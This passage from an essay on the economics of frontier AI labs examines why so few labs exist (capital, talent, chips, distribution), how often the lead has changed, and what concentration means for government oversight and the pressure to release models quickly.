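Capital is only one possible reason there are so few frontier labs. Skilled researchers are also scarce and take years to train. Korinek and Vipra explain that researchers prefer to work where they have plenty of chips and talented colleagues, so a new lab has to pay them extra to leave a leading one. Money and talent therefore attract each other, which makes their effects hard to separate.

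Meta's case comes closest to separating the effects of capital and talent. Llama 4 disappointed despite Meta's money and chips, and by its own account the company caught up only after hiring new researchers. Its money paid for those hires, and a company with less could not have afforded to wait and try again. Google's slow start after inventing the transformer suggests that research talent isn't enough on its own either.

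A chip shortage could also keep the number of labs small, however much investors are willing to spend. One company makes about 86% of AI accelerators, according to Akimitsu's figures, and TSMC does 90% of the advanced packaging. When production is limited, suppliers must decide whose orders to fill first. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that this favours companies that already own a cloud business, have many customers and make large profits. They can reserve chips early, spread the cost over many services and add their own models to software people already use.

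Microsoft and Amazon have all of these advantages, but neither is among the five frontier labs that Epoch AI tracks. Both have relied heavily on models from labs they invested in. Chips and cash were evidently not enough for them, although they may have tried less hard because they already stood to profit from those labs' success. For Chinese labs, which face export controls, a lack of chips is a much better explanation.

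Distribution explains even less about who builds the best models. Grok can reach X's huge audience and Muse can reach that of Meta's apps, but so far Grok has few paying users and Muse has made only a modest start. OpenAI, by contrast, began with no audience. Distribution seems to help a good model earn more, as cloud marketplaces do for Anthropic, but it doesn't seem to make a mediocre model popular.

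Early customers gave OpenAI a large lead. *capital and industry*, an earlier essay on the finances of AI, predicted that ChatGPT's memory of its users would make them reluctant to leave and produce extreme returns for the winners. That may be true of consumers, since ChatGPT still has the most users, but not of businesses, which bought so much from Anthropic in 2026 that it overtook OpenAI in revenue.

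Businesses may find it harder to switch AI providers in future. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* describes how labs are trying to tie in large customers by building AI into their daily operations, as older software companies did with their products. If this works, today's leaders could keep their customers even when a competitor has a slightly better model. A newcomer would then have to fund several years of losses as well as its research.

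Records of how customers work may also be worth more than Goldstein and Salib suggest. SpaceX agreed to buy the maker of Cursor partly for such records, but it was also buying customers, so the $60 billion price doesn't show what the data alone was worth.

### Challengers with money

The need for capital would shrink the number of labs if investors backed only the leaders, and for a while they seemed to be doing so. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, said the cost of building models had reduced the field to five "finalists": OpenAI with Microsoft, Anthropic with Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI. A year later, it saw a new group of well-funded labs, including SSI.

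By 2026, challengers were raising money on a scale few people had expected. SpaceX's and Meta's planned share sales and DeepSeek's October round totaled as much as $185 billion. An optimist could conclude that capital is no longer a barrier, because anyone with a credible plan can raise some.

But most of this money went to companies that were already rich. Meta and SpaceX have other businesses that investors value, so they can fail with one model and pay for another. SSI and Thinking Machines have raised much less and may get only one or two attempts. The barrier to entry is as high as before, but more companies can now afford to enter, and some can afford to try repeatedly.

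xAI's experience suggests that entry is also less risky than the spending figures imply. In economic theory, a market is "contestable" if firms can enter and leave at no cost, because the threat of new competitors then disciplines the existing ones. Korinek and Vipra cited xAI as a sign that frontier AI was contestable for anyone willing to spend enough, since its Grok-2 model reached the top three on a popular ranking within 17 months of the company's founding. xAI later fell behind, but its rental deal with Anthropic showed that chips are only partly a sunk cost while other labs want them.

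If demand for chips fell, that protection would disappear just when a struggling lab needed it. Investors might then be much less willing to fund challengers, and the industry could suddenly become more concentrated.

### What changes of leadership imply

The lead has changed hands often. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. In March 2024, Anthropic briefly took first place in a ranking based on users' votes, and Google took it in August. By November, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 in that ranking. The top four were so close that users preferred OpenAI's best model to fourth-placed Anthropic's only 58% of the time.

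Capital cannot easily explain such quick changes, because a company's access to money doesn't usually rise and fall within a few months. Research ideas, the timing of releases and luck are better explanations. Anthropic's rise is especially hard to attribute to spending. According to Epoch AI, its cloud bill was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue soon afterwards.

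The group of leading labs has changed much less than the ranking within it. Sequoia's five finalists are the same five labs that Epoch AI tracks in 2026. Meta and xAI both fell behind in between, but kept competing because they could pay for another attempt. Inflection, which had no wealthy parent company, dropped out in 2024.

This pattern fits Sutton's theory better than a natural monopoly. Labs keep raising their spending to match each other, a small group survives, and no lab leads for long. But five labs are too few to prove anything, and they have competed at this level of spending for only two or three years. Many digital markets had a similar period of fierce competition and heavy losses before one or two companies dominated them.

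The turnover could also end if AI systems start doing most of the research. A lab with a slightly better model would then improve faster than its competitors, and a lead of a few months might become permanent. AI systems already drive enough of Anthropic's research to make this a serious possibility, but the other leading labs also use AI in their research, so AI-driven research doesn't yet favour any one lab.

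### What follows for oversight

A government can supervise five companies more easily than fifty. It can put inspectors in each one, learn how each tests its models and notice when one behaves differently from the others. Chip supply is also concentrated, so officials could track most of the world's advanced chips by working with a few manufacturers. But Akimitsu notes that the most concentrated suppliers are often abroad. American competition law can't reach them, so governments use export controls and subsidies instead.

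Supervising the leading labs would not control the technology for long. If Goldstein and Salib are right, other labs will match a new frontier model within about six months, and some will release the weights for anyone to download. Close supervision of five labs would give governments about half a year to prepare for each new ability. That time could be valuable for fixing software or planning other defences, but supervision wouldn't prevent misuse afterwards.

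Having fewer labs also gives each one more power. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) calls this power "private governance" because a company's terms of service can have effects similar to a law's. He thinks the danger is greatest when people need a service, can't easily replace it, can't see how the company makes decisions and have no effective way to appeal. A hospital that had built its work around one lab's model could be in that position if the lab changed its rules.

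Governments may come to depend on the labs in the same way. University researchers often can't afford enough compute to check a lab's claims about its own models, so officials may have to rely on information from the companies they are supposed to supervise. Korinek and Vipra warn that if AI could eventually do any intellectual work, the companies controlling it would have unprecedented political and social power. If that made the labs more powerful than their inspectors, no inspection scheme would work well.

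Heavy spending also gives labs a reason to hurry. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that a lab recovers much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $400 million a week, after the cost of running it for customers, until a competitor releases a better one 16 weeks later. The lab earns $6.4 billion, for a profit of $400 million. If it delays the release by two weeks for more safety tests and the competitor doesn't wait, it earns $5.6 billion and loses $400 million.

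A profitable lab faces similar pressure. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that labs have to put every dollar they earn into the next training run, because competitors would soon overtake a lab that stopped to collect its profits. Long contracts also make it harder to stop. Anthropic's commitments for the year after September 2026 come to nearly $1.4 billion a week. If it paused research, it could still use some of the contracted capacity to serve customers, but it would owe the money either way.

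Reducing the number of labs wouldn't necessarily slow this race. A single lab with no serious competitor could wait, but it would have the most power and the least reason to listen to anyone. Two to five labs of similar strength may race as hard as a dozen, because each can see that one good model could make it the leader. Korinek and Vipra point out that some ways of increasing competition, such as releasing model weights, would be dangerous if the models themselves were. Goldstein and Salib would leave the market alone for now, because they think it is competitive and that the hope of large profits encourages innovation. Their argument is mainly about prices and quality, and less about whether labs release models too early.

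A rule that made every frontier lab wait for the same tests would make it easier for labs to be cautious, because none would lose customers to a lab that had skipped them. The rule would have to cover Chinese labs too, or they would use the time to catch up. American and Chinese organisations released nearly 90% of the frontier models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover most of the industry, but they are also the two most determined not to let each other get ahead.
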